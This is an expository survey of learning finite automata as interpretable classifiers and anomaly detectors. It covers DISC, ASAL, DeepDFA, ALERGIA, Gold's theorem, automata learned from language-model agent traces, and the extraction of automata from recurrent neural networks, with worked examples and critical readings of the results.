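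ALFRED is the best case for automata, because DISC reaches 99 per cent with about five states and nine edges per class. On MIT-AR, a typical DISC automaton has three states and fewer than two edges between them, so it does little more than detect one or two informative sensor signals. The order of signals seems to matter little in that home, which would explain why the 1-gram model performs best.

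The plain DFA learner keeps the prefix tree almost as it is and merges only nodes after which the training traces all belong to the class or all belong to other classes. Every other node becomes a separate state that stores the share of positive traces. This is much cruder than evidence-driven merging or an exact search, so DISC's 32-point lead on Crystal Island is weak evidence of how it compares with good automaton learners. But the crude method beats both DISC and the LSTM on the malware data, perhaps because members of a family begin with nearly the same system calls and a tree can memorise these openings. Its malware automata have more than 320 states per family, compared with fewer than 10 for DISC. On these data, DISC's readable automata are therefore 10 to 13 points less accurate than the plain learner's unreadable ones.

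A further experiment tested early decisions. A correct answer after t symbols earned 1 − t/40 points, or zero if t was 40 or more. DISC averaged 0.840 on ALFRED, 0.337 on StarCraft and 0.203 on BootCompleted, just behind the LSTM's 0.855, 0.341 and 0.218. The n-gram models did worse. However, each method could use its confidence at later points in the trace to choose the best time to answer, which a real monitoring system cannot do.

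### Later comparisons

Katzouris and Paliouras (2022) compared DISC with their own learner, ASAL, in *Learning Automata-Based Complex Event Patterns in Answer Set Programming*. The data were 644 simulations of tumours under drug treatment, about a fifth of which the researchers had labelled as interesting. Each trace recorded the number of living tumour cells at 49 time points, with the counts sorted into ten ranges. The F₁ score combines the share of accepted traces that are interesting with the share of interesting traces that the automaton accepts.

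| Learner | F₁ on new traces | States | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 0.70 | 13 | 3 seconds |
| Evidence-driven merging | 0.72 | 12 | 3 seconds |
| DISC | 0.83 | 10 | 51 minutes |
| ASAL | 0.89 | 3 | 1 minute |

ASAL also searches for an automaton that minimises training errors first and size second, but it states the problem in answer set programming, a logic language with its own solvers. The minute was a time limit, and Katzouris and Paliouras took the best automaton found within it. On 50,000 simulations, DISC and both merging methods ran out of memory, while a version of ASAL that revises its automaton using one small batch at a time scored 0.86 in 13 minutes. These results come from one dataset, chosen by ASAL's designers, who do not report how they set DISC's penalties. Still, the gap in training time is too large for tuning alone to explain easily. One drawback of ASAL's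 automata is that several edges may apply to the same input, so a reader has to follow several runs at once.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can also find automata. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) starts with a network that stores, for each symbol, the probability of moving from any state to any other. Gradually lowering a "temperature" during training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. By the end, each state has one next state per symbol, and a standard algorithm removes the superfluous states. The trained network is itself an automaton, so the automaton's diagram describes the classifier exactly.

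Umili and Capobianco tested this on random automata with 10 to 30 states. An exact learner based on a SAT solver matched DeepDFA's accuracy up to 20 states but ran out of memory at 30, where DeepDFA's better runs labelled all the test words correctly. With 1 per cent of the training labels flipped, the exact learner failed on every random automaton, while DeepDFA averaged 94 to 99.6 per cent accuracy. But the noise made some of DeepDFA's automata much larger. For targets with 10 states and three letters, its automata averaged 37 states. The tests did not include DISC and used artificial languages, so it is unclear whether DeepDFA would match the LSTM on data such as Crystal Island.

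The n-gram models of 2021 may also have been too weak, because they looked back at most one symbol. In *Promoting Simple Agents*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) built automata whose states are the last few events. With a suitable window, these were about as accurate as LSTMs and small Transformers on five real event logs. The task was to predict the next event rather than classify the whole trace, so the result applies only partly to classification.

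### What one can do with a learned automaton

A DFA classifier can be translated, queried and changed with methods that computer scientists developed long before anyone used automata as classifiers. Shvo and colleagues demonstrate four uses on the office example and leave measuring how much each one helps people to a later study.

**Translation.** With W and M for the restrooms, C for coffee and Σ for the whole alphabet, the coffee automaton becomes this regular expression:

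((Σ∖{W, M, H2, H3})\* (H2 | H3) (Σ∖{A, B, H1, H2})\* (H1 | H2))\* (Σ∖{W, M, H2, H3})\* C Σ\*

The large bracket describes any number of trips from q₀ to q₃ and back. The rest of the expression describes a last stay in q₀, then the coffee, then anything.

One can also state properties in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Eventually coffee" is true of every trace the automaton accepts. Shvo and colleagues give the stronger property "always eventually coffee", but this is false because the automaton also accepts the trace "B, H1, coffee, H1", where no coffee follows the last H1. Umili and Capobianco point out that the usual version of the logic for finite traces can express only some regular languages. Translating the automaton for the even-number language, for example, requires a richer logic.

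None of these translations shows which parts of the automaton matter. In the office example, the agent reaches the coffee machine only if coffee is its goal. A two-state automaton that accepts once it reads "coffee" would therefore produce the same classifications as the original on every permitted route. The edges to and from q₃ probably exist because the objective rewards reaching the rejecting state q₁. An office at the start of a route is the agent's starting point, but an office after a hallway may be its goal. A reader unaware of this could easily conclude that the hallways help to predict coffee.

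A **counterfactual explanation** of a rejected trace gives the smallest change that would make the automaton accept it. DISC measures change by edit distance, the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace. The trace A, H2, H1, men's restroom ends in q₁, but replacing the restroom with coffee leads to q₂. A simple template turns this into the sentence "The classifier would have accepted the trace if it had observed coffee instead of the men's restroom."

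A program can find the fewest edits that make the automaton accept the trace by searching a graph whose nodes each pair a position in the trace with a state of the automaton. Keeping a symbol advances both and counts as zero edits. Replacing a symbol also advances both, but it counts as one edit and can follow any edge. Deleting a symbol advances only the position, and inserting one advances only the state; each counts as one edit. The path with the fewest edits that reaches an accepting state at the end of the trace gives the edits. Several paths may tie, and here inserting coffee before A would also work, so edit distance alone does not identify the most sensible explanation.

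The same procedure works on real data. A DISC automaton for the malware family DroidKungFu4 rejects a trace of six system calls because the last one, "read", takes the automaton out of an accepting state. The counterfactual, removing "read", is correct, but only an expert on Android malware could judge whether it makes sense.

A program can check whether the coffee automaton ever accepts a trace in which the agent visits a restroom before getting coffee. It builds a second automaton that accepts exactly those traces, runs it alongside the classifier, and looks for a path on which both accept. If there is none, the classifier rejects all such traces, whatever their length. In this case, both accept the trace A, H2, restroom, H1, coffee. The classifier is in q₃ when it reads "restroom", and it ignores the visit because q₃ has no edge for restrooms. The training traces could not have revealed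 this because the agents in them go straight to their goals.

**Adding a rule.** The same construction, called a product, can enforce the missing rule. The second automaton now has three states, for "neither yet", "coffee came first" and "restroom came first", and rejects only in the last. The product has at most 12 states, which reduce to six. A person could enforce the same rule with only four states by adding an edge for restrooms from q₃ to q₁, though this would change how a few unusual traces are classified. Either automaton may reject traces that belong to the class, so Shvo and colleagues advise checking the new automaton against the data.

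These guarantees apply to individual automata, not to the whole classifier. DISC outputs the class with the highest probability, even if every automaton rejects the trace. The modified coffee automaton will reject A, H2, restroom, H1, coffee, but DISC may still predict "coffee". Likewise, the counterfactual for DroidKungFu4 makes that family's automaton accept, but it may not change the final prediction. Enforcing a rule would require either excluding a class whenever its automaton breaks the rule or checking all the automata and the Bayesian step together.

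### Where the method reaches its limits

Shvo and colleagues report that DISC struggles with tasks that involve counting or need a large memory. An automaton with 10 states can distinguish only 10 kinds of history, which may be why DISC falls behind on long traces. DISC's objective also compares the automaton's output with the final label at every prefix, although the rest of the word can still change the answer. On random words of 20 letters, the correct even-number automaton is therefore wrong at 10 of the 21 prefixes on average. An automaton that always accepts is wrong at 10.5, so the objective barely favours the right automaton over a useless one. DeepDFA compares only the final output with the label. With 15 per cent of the labels wrong, it still learned the language of words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's.

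**Solver time.** The solver had 15 minutes for each automaton. On most datasets DISC tried 11 values of the edge penalty, so a single run on the 11 StarCraft classes could take up to 30 hours of solver time. If the solver reaches the time limit, the automaton it returns is not guaranteed to be optimal.

**Tuning for noise.** The right edge penalty depends on how noisy the data are. For DISC, Shvo and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 10 and kept the one that worked best on validation data. MIT-AR had too few traces for a validation set, so they chose among three high values there by fit to the training data, which is a poor guide to how well an automaton generalises. State merging can tolerate noise too, but it also requires an estimate of how much to expect. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* sketches a version that rejects a merge if the resulting mix of labels would be too unlikely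 given the user's estimate of the error rate.

**Numerical inputs.** DISC reads one symbol at a time from a finite alphabet, so someone must first convert measurements into ranges and combine several signals into one. ASAL avoids the second step by labelling edges with conditions that the user defines in advance. For example, a condition can test whether there are fewer living cells than necrotic ones (those the drug has killed). With all three signals from the tumour simulations, automata with such conditions reached an F₁ score of 0.97 with three states and five edges. Automata that could only test whether a signal was in a particular range scored 0.90 and needed 53 edges, which made them harder to read. ASAL still relied on ten fixed ranges per signal.

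*Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn the boundaries themselves. Its extension of L\* can exactly recover a condition such as "a temperature above 6.5 and at most 23/3 degrees" by a kind of binary search through the fractions. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of edges and the length of the fractions in binary. But each step of the trace may contain only one number, and like L\* the method needs a teacher, which a hospital or a security firm with a fixed set of labelled records does not have.

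## Automata learned from records without labels

People who learn automata from software usually have only accepted words, because one can observe what a software system does, not what it doesn't do (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022, *FlexFringe*). A server's log, for example, lists the requests that clients made but not requests that could never occur. The learners described so far all need labels. With only the accepted words of the even-number sample (b, aa, bb and aba), no merge can fail, so RPNI returns the smallest and least informative automaton, a single state that accepts everything.

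### Gold's theorem

In 1967, eleven years before his hardness result, Gold proved that no single learner can identify every regular language from its words alone. In his setting, the learner receives the words of a language one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and every word appears eventually. After each word, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

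The proof uses a one-letter alphabet. Let Lₙ contain the words of one to n a's, so L₁ contains only a, and L₂ contains a and aa. Let L∞ contain all nonempty words of a's. All these languages are regular. Suppose a learner succeeds on every Lₙ and receives the word a again and again. At some point it must answer L₁. If the words then alternate between a and aa, it must eventually answer L₂. Once aaa is added to the rotation, it must eventually answer L₃, and so on. The words it receives form a complete presentation of L∞, but it changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails on L∞.

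Rejected words would remove this difficulty. The learner could answer L∞ until it saw a rejected word, and from then on answer with the language whose longest word is just shorter than the shortest rejected word so far.

The proof also assumes an adversary who withholds the longer words to mislead the learner. If the words come from a fixed random source instead, their frequencies provide information that Gold's learner does not have. Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, presented algorithms that use such a sample to identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton that describes the source. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) continues this work for traces that arrive as a stream.

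### Probabilities in place of rejections

A probabilistic DFA has no accepting states. Each state q has a probability S(q, a) for every symbol a and a probability F(q) that the trace ends there, and these add up to 1. The probability of a trace a₁a₂…aₙ that passes through the states q₀, q₁, …, qₙ is the product along its path:

S(q₀, a₁) × S(q₁, a₂) × … × S(qₙ₋₁, aₙ) × F(qₙ)

Here is an invented automaton for sessions in which people read and write files:

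| State | Read | Write | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 50%, stay in 1 | 30%, go to 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 10%, go to 1 | 10%, stay in 2 | 80% |

The trace "read, write" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12. A low probability replaces a rejection, but somebody has to choose the threshold below which a trace is suspicious. A long trace can have a low probability even if its steps are common. Ten reads in a row only repeat the most common step, yet their probability is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0024 for three writes in a row. A monitor should therefore compare the average factor per step, which is 0.46 for the reads and 0.22 for the writes.

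### One merge with ALERGIA

Carrasco and Oncina published the best-known learner for such automata, ALERGIA, in 1994. It merges the nodes of a prefix tree, but it compares frequencies where RPNI compares labels. Suppose n₁ traces reach one node and f₁ of them continue with a certain symbol, and the numbers for another node are n₂ and f₂. The two nodes are compatible on that symbol if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

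The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The user chooses ε, and a smaller ε allows larger differences and so more merges. ALERGIA applies the same test to the share of traces that end at each node, then repeats these comparisons for the nodes' successors.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 sessions with these counts:

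| Node | Traces | Continue with read | Continue with write | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| read | 500 | 240 | 160 | 100 |
| write | 300 | 30 | 30 | 240 |
| read, read | 240 | 115 | 77 | 48 |
| read, write | 160 | 12 | 20 | 128 |

With ε = 0.05, the square root is 1.358. To decide whether to merge "read" with the start, ALERGIA compares 48 with 50 per cent, 32 with 30 per cent, and 20 with 20 per cent. The permitted difference is 1.358 × (0.032 + 0.045), or 10.4 percentage points, so all three pass. The merge would also join "read, read" with "read" and "read, write" with "write". The limits for these two pairs are 14.8 and 18.6 points, and the largest difference is 2.5 points. If the deeper nodes also pass, ALERGIA makes the merge, and the edge for "read" becomes a loop at the start.

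"Write" cannot be merged with the start, because only 10 per cent of the traces continue with a read after a write, compared with 50 per cent at the start. This difference of 40 points exceeds the limit of 12.1. "Write" therefore becomes a second state, and the result resembles the automaton above.

The test depends heavily on the amount of data. If only ten traces reach each node, the limit is 86 points and nearly any two nodes are compatible. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012), which extends ALERGIA to systems with inputs and outputs, explicitly treats two nodes as compatible when there is no evidence against it. Rare behaviour may therefore be merged into a common state, which is a problem if the reader is looking for an attack. With a million traces at each node, a difference of 0.3 points is enough to keep two nodes apart, and the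 diagram shows many distinctions that may not be of interest.

Partial remedies exist. Verwer and Hammerschmidt's software, FlexFringe, usually starts with the states that the most traces reach, because merges of those states have the most evidence. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* shows how to combine the frequency test with a rule from the user, such as forbidding merges between states in which the machine's physical condition differs.

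Verwer and Hammerschmidt also used their automata to find anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system. The smaller automata were more convoluted and harder to read than the larger ones, but they detected anomalies better. They also outperformed an existing detector based on neural networks.

### Durations and numbers

A log usually records when each event happened, but an ordinary automaton doesn't use these times. In a timed automaton, each symbol comes with the delay since the previous one, and each edge has a time range as well as a symbol. A reply within five seconds might lead to a "normal" state and a later reply to an "overloaded" one. *Anomaly Detection in a Digital Video Broadcasting System Using Timed Automata* (2017) uses RTI+, a state-merging learner that finds the ranges from unlabelled traces. RTI+ accepts only whole numbers, so the user has to round the measured times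 first, and finer rounding makes the learned ranges more sensitive.

A regression automaton attaches a number to each symbol and predicts a number in each state, such as the average of the values observed there. Hammerschmidt and colleagues score state merges by the mean squared error of the predictions. Two histories thus share a state if similar values tend to follow them, even if the symbols differ.

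### A quota of anomalies

*Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization* (Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues, 2023) makes up for the missing labels with the user's estimate of how many traces are anomalous, say between 10 and 20 per cent. The learner looks for the smallest ordinary DFA that accepts a number of traces within those bounds, and the accepted traces are classed as anomalous. The method assumes that the rule separating anomalies from normal traces is simpler than any rule that mixes the two.

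The learner starts with a very small automaton and adds a state whenever an integer program has no solution. Like DISC's program, this program assigns a state to every prefix, and two further constraints keep the number of accepted traces within the bounds. There may be no solution at any size. For example, if the sample consists of the word a twice and the bounds require exactly one accepted trace, no DFA works, because a DFA accepts either both copies or neither.

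Finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard here as well, because a quota on accepted traces can encode labels. Suppose we want a DFA that accepts two words and rejects three others. We put four copies of each of the first two words and one copy of each of the other three into the sample, and require exactly eight accepted traces. Accepting any of the other three would add one, two or three to a multiple of four, so the total is eight only if the DFA accepts the first two words and rejects the rest. A fast method that works for every quota would therefore solve Gold's NP-hard problem of finding the smallest DFA from labelled words.

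In a variant with only a lower bound, the user also fixes the number of states, and the learner looks for an automaton that accepts as few traces as the bound allows. If the number of states were not fixed, the smallest solution would be the automaton that accepts everything.

Lutz and colleagues tested both versions on the household plans from ALFRED. For each of the seven tasks, they mixed plans for that task with plans for the others in a ratio of nine to one, which gave 250 to 368 training traces. The bounds were the true share of anomalies, rounded down and up to a whole per cent. The version with two bounds found a two-state automaton for every task in less than 0.2 seconds. Its F₁ scores were 1.00 on three tasks, 0.77 on two, 0.67 on one and 0.46 on one. The paper describes these once as test scores and once as training scores. Even the lowest is well above the score of about 0.18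 that labelling every trace as anomalous would get. In the version with a fixed size, two states also worked well, and some larger automata did markedly worse.

These are easy conditions, because a plan for a different task is likely to contain actions that distinguish it and the learner was given nearly exact bounds on the share of anomalies. When Lutz and colleagues widened the bounds by up to five percentage points, the scores became erratic. Their explanation is that a group of normal traces may fit within the wider bounds and be easier to describe than the real anomalies. In a hospital, for example, the learner might classify traces from the children's ward as anomalous. The automaton would be easy to read and would meet every constraint, so a reader could not detect the mistake from the data.

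The paper also adds penalties that make the diagram tidier by favouring loops, parallel edges or a state that no trace can leave. On the same data, different penalties produced automata that looked different and also classified traces differently. Lutz and colleagues say that no version is clearly the best and leave the choice to the user, whose preference for a layout can therefore change which traces count as anomalies.

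### What people have read off the diagrams

Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe four cases in which people interpreted a learned automaton by looking at it.

The printer controller gave the clearest result. Its diagram has too many states to follow one by one, but the deadlocks, from which the software cannot continue, are easily visible at the bottom as thinly connected chains. Engineers who knew the controller's design recognised them, which helped reveal bugs the developers had not known about. The learner was active, however, so it could try sequences that a passive log might never contain.

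Jana Schmidt and Stefan Kramer learned a timed automaton from measurements of gene activity in yeast. Its states form a ring that matches the known cell cycle. This match is good evidence that the learner works, but weaker evidence that biologists can learn something new from the diagram.

For car-following, the symbols combine the distance to the car in front with the difference in speed. One loop runs through states 1, 6, 11 and 16. The symbols on its edges describe a driver who is close behind the other car and first slower, then equally fast, then faster, then equally fast again. Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as following at short range, where the driver keeps correcting small differences in speed. They found similar loops for intermediate and long distances, and states between the loops that show how drivers switch from one to another. The interpretation is convincing,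 but the researchers do not report checking it with drivers.

In the wind automaton, each state contains a predicted change in wind speed, and each edge has the range of speeds that activates it. The top state predicts no change, and the states below it are the exceptions. An expert who thinks a forecast is wrong can trace the path that led to it and compare it with similar situations.

In all four cases, the reader used knowledge that the diagram did not contain. A person who had never seen the controller's design could have noticed the chains at the bottom, but would not have known they were faults.

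### Traces of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in many steps, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. Records of these steps, called traces, are long and hard to survey. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues learned automata from twelve public datasets of traces, covering coding, web browsing, desktop work and customer service. Each dataset contains 184 to 8,337 traces.

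The method converts each message into a symbol, such as "search" or "edit", from a set of 6 to 42, and builds a prefix tree. It then merges all nodes whose last symbol is the same, without a statistical test, and deletes most edges that occurred only once. In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", merging turns the two searches into one state and creates a loop between "search" and "edit". The automaton always has one state per symbol plus a start state, so the state counts in the study, 7 to 43, result from the choice of symbols rather than from anything learned about the agents.

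These automata replayed at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in new traces and rejected at least 99.9 per cent of traces with shuffled steps. ALERGIA's automata fitted about equally well but had up to six times as many states. The paper also reports automata up to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, but this comparison means little because RPNI is designed for samples that include rejected words.

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues replayed each trace and recorded features such as how often it visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how improbable the trace's steps were. They trained an ensemble of 200 small decision trees on these features, using traces labelled as successes or failures. To predict the next step, they gave a language model either the likely continuations from the current state or the output of Agent Workflow Memory, an existing method that extracts typical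 sequences from successful traces. The table gives results for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Traces | States | Failure: AUC | Next step correct, workflow memory | Next step correct, automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| ATBench (safe or unsafe runs) | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 | 47.8% | 62.5% |
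| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 | 55.0% | 70.7% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 10 | 0.703 | 74.7% | 100.0% |

The failure-prediction results are good, but they are only partly due to the automaton. Whether a trace fits the automaton is almost useless for predicting its success (the AUC is about 0.5). The predictions come from the tree ensemble, which cannot be read the way the automaton can. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the AUC on SWE-agent was 0.813 using features from the automaton and 0.793 using features taken directly from the sequences. Cho and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when a run repeats itself too much. It achieved an F₁ score of 0.904 after about a third of the run, but 84 per cent of these runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

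Knowing the current state reduced the average uncertainty about the next step from 2.44 to 0.93 bits on five datasets. A table of which symbol follows which does equally well, as the paper acknowledges, because a state records only the last symbol. The automaton is in effect that table drawn as a graph. It is similar to but simpler than the automata of Bollig and colleagues, whose states are the last few events. The perfect score on SWE-smith is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that an LSTM predicted only 86 per cent of the next steps on that dataset.

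The language model also did better with less of the graph. On customer service for a retailer, it predicted 65.1 per cent of the next steps correctly when it received only the continuations from the current state, and 52.2 per cent when it received the whole automaton. (The researchers used this dataset to choose the format.)

Cho and colleagues also argue that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. Their better evidence is that automata learned from one model's traces could replay, on average, 96 to 99 per cent of the steps of the other models. They also point out that one automaton learned from four models' traces can replay the traces of each, but this result is close to guaranteed because the automaton contains the steps of all four.

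### Symbols, missing edges and causes

A learner cannot use differences between events that share a symbol. Cho and colleagues grouped the coding agent's 175 different commands into seven categories before learning began, so the diagram cannot show whether two kinds of search lead to different results. For a customer service agent, symbols that record only the type of message give six states, while symbols that name each tool give 18. The automata fit new traces almost perfectly at every level of detail the researchers tried, so fit cannot be used to choose the right level, but failure prediction can help. On the three customer service datasets, the coarsest symbols lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.20, but on SWE-agent they made almost no difference. Hammerschmidt and colleagues suggest choosing the symbols for a purpose. For instance, the states of a wind automaton would relate to a turbine's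 physical limits if the automaton's wind speed ranges began and ended at the speeds where the turbine switches on or off.

The merge rule can also create patterns that no agent followed. If every trace contains exactly two searches with one edit between them, the automaton still has a loop and accepts a trace with a hundred searches. A missing edge means only that the step did not occur in the data, or that it occurred once and the method deleted it. The step may still be possible. Deleting steps that occur only once is a poor default for a safety audit, because the auditor may need to see the one run in which an agent did something alarming.

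A path can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. Failed runs of the coding agent SWE-agent contained more than twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 against 25.3 on average), but a hard task could equally cause both the loops and the failure. On WebArena, the successful runs had more loops (9.9 against 6.4), perhaps because finding the right page takes some exploring.

Reaching the "submit" state was the strongest sign of success for the coding agent, but making the agent submit sooner would not necessarily improve it. 56 per cent of the failed runs belonged to a group of short runs that nearly always ended with a submission, so the agent was already often submitting wrong work. As with the arrows of a Bayesian network, we have to make a change to find out what it would do. For example, we could interrupt a random half of the runs that enter a loop and compare how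 many succeed in each half.

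## Automata and graphs extracted from neural networks

Researchers who have access to a system itself, such as a trained neural network, can give it any input and inspect its internal values, rather than relying only on records of what it did. Since the early 1990s, they have used this access to extract DFAs from recurrent networks.

### Why hidden vectors form groups

A recurrent network keeps its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden vector. At each step it computes the next hidden vector from the current one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a simple classifier labels the final vector "accept" or "reject". A DFA works the same way, except that it has a finite set of states instead of a continuous range of vectors.

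A network that has learned to accept words with an even number of a's might have a single number as its hidden vector, say 0.08 after bb and 0.12 after aa, but 0.91 after a and 0.88 after bab. The network has to treat bb and aa alike whatever follows, and nearly equal vectors make this easy. Its vectors for bb and a must differ, because it has to treat those words differently. The vectors therefore tend to gather in groups, and each group acts as a state.

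The network may use several groups for one state. This does little harm, because a standard algorithm can merge equivalent states afterwards. It is worse if the groups don't stay apart. If every symbol moves the number in the example 0.002 closer to 0.5, the two groups meet after about 200 symbols, and from then on the network's state no longer distinguishes even from odd. John Kolen argued in 1994 that tiny differences between vectors can also grow exponentially, so that two vectors from one group later separate. An automaton that treats the group as a single state would then describe the network incorrectly. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a 2020 paper, adds that a network trained on a regular language may accept a non-regular language, even if it generalises well. In that case no DFA describes it exactly.

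### Dividing the space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks whose neurons give outputs between 0 and 1. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide each neuron's range into q equal intervals. With N neurons, this gives q^N cells.
2. Make the cell of the network's initial vector the start state.
3. From each state, feed the network every symbol and note the cell in which the new vector falls. If no earlier vector has reached that cell, make it a new state and let this vector represent the whole cell from now on. If the cell is already a state, just add the edge.
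4. Stop when every state has an edge for every symbol. A state accepts if the network's output neuron is above 0.5 there.
5. Reduce the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

In a worked example, a network with two neurons has learned to accept words of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. Dividing each neuron's range into q = 3 intervals gives nine cells. From the start cell, one symbol leads back to the same cell and the other leads to a second cell, from which the search finds two more. The search ends with six states and never reaches the other three cells. The smallest DFA for this language has four states, three for the number of consecutive 0s just read (none, one or two) and one for words that already contain 000.

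Different values of q can give different automata, so Omlin and Giles start with q = 2 and raise it until the DFA classifies every training word correctly. They tested this on a random language whose smallest DFA has 10 states, using 25 networks of eight neurons for each size of training set. The table gives average error rates on new words.

| Training words | Length of test words | Network | DFA with the smallest q | DFAs with larger q |
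|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 1 to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 1 to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

When the network had learned the language reasonably well, the DFA was much more accurate than the network, especially on long words. A likely reason is that the automaton returns to an exact state after every symbol, so small errors in the vector cannot add up. Choosing q by comparing the DFA with the training labels, rather than with the network's outputs, also helps because it favours a correct automaton over one that reproduces the network's errors.

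The method's weakness is the large number of cells. Eight neurons with q = 10 give 100 million cells, although the search visits only some of them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested the method with q = 2 on more modern networks, the smallest of which had about 10¹⁵ cells. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete, although they often had more than 60,000 states. Because edges were missing, they could process almost no words of 1,000 symbols.

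### Clustering the vectors

Clustering avoids the empty cells by covering only the regions that the network uses. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, run a trained network on a set of words and record its hidden vector after every symbol. The k-means algorithm then divides these vectors into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. Each cluster becomes a state, and an extra start state represents the moment before the first symbol. A state accepts if the network's classifier accepts its cluster's centre.

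To find the edges, the program counts how often each symbol led from one cluster to another, and for each cluster and symbol it keeps only the most frequent target. Suppose the symbol 1 led from cluster 3 to cluster 5 in 90 cases and to cluster 2 in 10. The automaton gets an edge to cluster 5 and omits the other 10 cases. If every edge independently left out a tenth of the cases, the automaton would match the network at every step of a 20-symbol run about 12 per cent of the time.

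The user has to choose k, the number of clusters. For the language of words without 000, which needs four states, Hou and Zhou looked for the smallest k at which the automaton was at least 70 per cent accurate. The average was 13.6 for a network type with one gate (a unit that controls what the network remembers or forgets), 31.8 for LSTMs, which have three gates, and 72.2 for simple networks without gates. Three of the five GRUs (gated recurrent units), which have two gates, did not reach 70 per cent even with 200 clusters. The clusters of these networks did not match the four states well.

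They also applied the method to networks trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The symbols are English words, and the best automata had only two clusters. Many of the words that lead to the accepting state are positive, such as "wonderful" and "spectacular". In other automata, the same edge leads to the rejecting state, and most of its words are negative, such as "dullest" and "confusing". The table gives averages over five networks of each type.

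| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| No gates | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

A variant that also considers which vectors come from the same review reached fidelities of 72 to 78 per cent. The automaton and the network therefore disagree on about one review in four, so Hou and Zhou are far too optimistic when they conclude that such automata could replace their networks where lives are at stake because a person can follow them. The fidelity might be lower on new reviews, since Hou and Zhou built the automata from the same 200 reviews they used for testing. With two states, an automaton also can't weigh five words of praise against one complaint. The word lists are still interesting, but they only show which words tend to move the network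 in one direction, not how it combines them.

### The network as teacher

Both methods above divide the space before establishing which distinctions matter. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network as the teacher for L\*. The network answers a membership query by classifying the word, so the remaining difficulty is the equivalence query.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton. Its states are regions of the network's hidden space, which starts as a single region. The program explores the proposed DFA and the regions side by side, starting with the shortest words, and looks for two kinds of conflict.

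In a classification conflict, the network and the proposed DFA classify the current word differently. L\* then uses the word as a counterexample to improve its proposal.

In a clustering conflict, two words u and v lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed DFA. L\* always proposes a smallest DFA, so some continuation w must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The program runs uw and vw through the network. If the network and the DFA classify either word differently, that word is a counterexample. If they classify both words the same way, the region is too coarse. The program then splits it by training a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between the vectors, and starts exploring again.

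Suppose that L\* proposes the correct two-state automaton for words with an even number of a's while there is still only one region. The empty word and the word a are in the same region but lead to different states of the automaton. The network agrees with the automaton in accepting the empty word and rejecting a, so the program splits the region. It accepts the proposal once it has explored everything without finding a conflict. Because a very coarse division can end the search too early, the program makes the first split fine, which can produce about a thousand regions.

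Every counterexample found in this way is a word on which the network and the DFA disagree, so each state of the final DFA reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. By contrast, an unlucky clustering can create unnecessary states. However, the search can end without finding a conflict even when the network and the DFA disagree on words it never tried.

In tests on random languages with small DFAs, the method recovered the target language exactly in 36 of 54 cases, within 30 seconds each. For GRU networks trained on 10-state languages with three letters, the extracted DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random words, even when the words were 1,000 symbols long.

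Failed extractions may be more useful than successful ones. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search never found a good DFA for this network, and the last one it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training words. Weiss and colleagues write that such cases are "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

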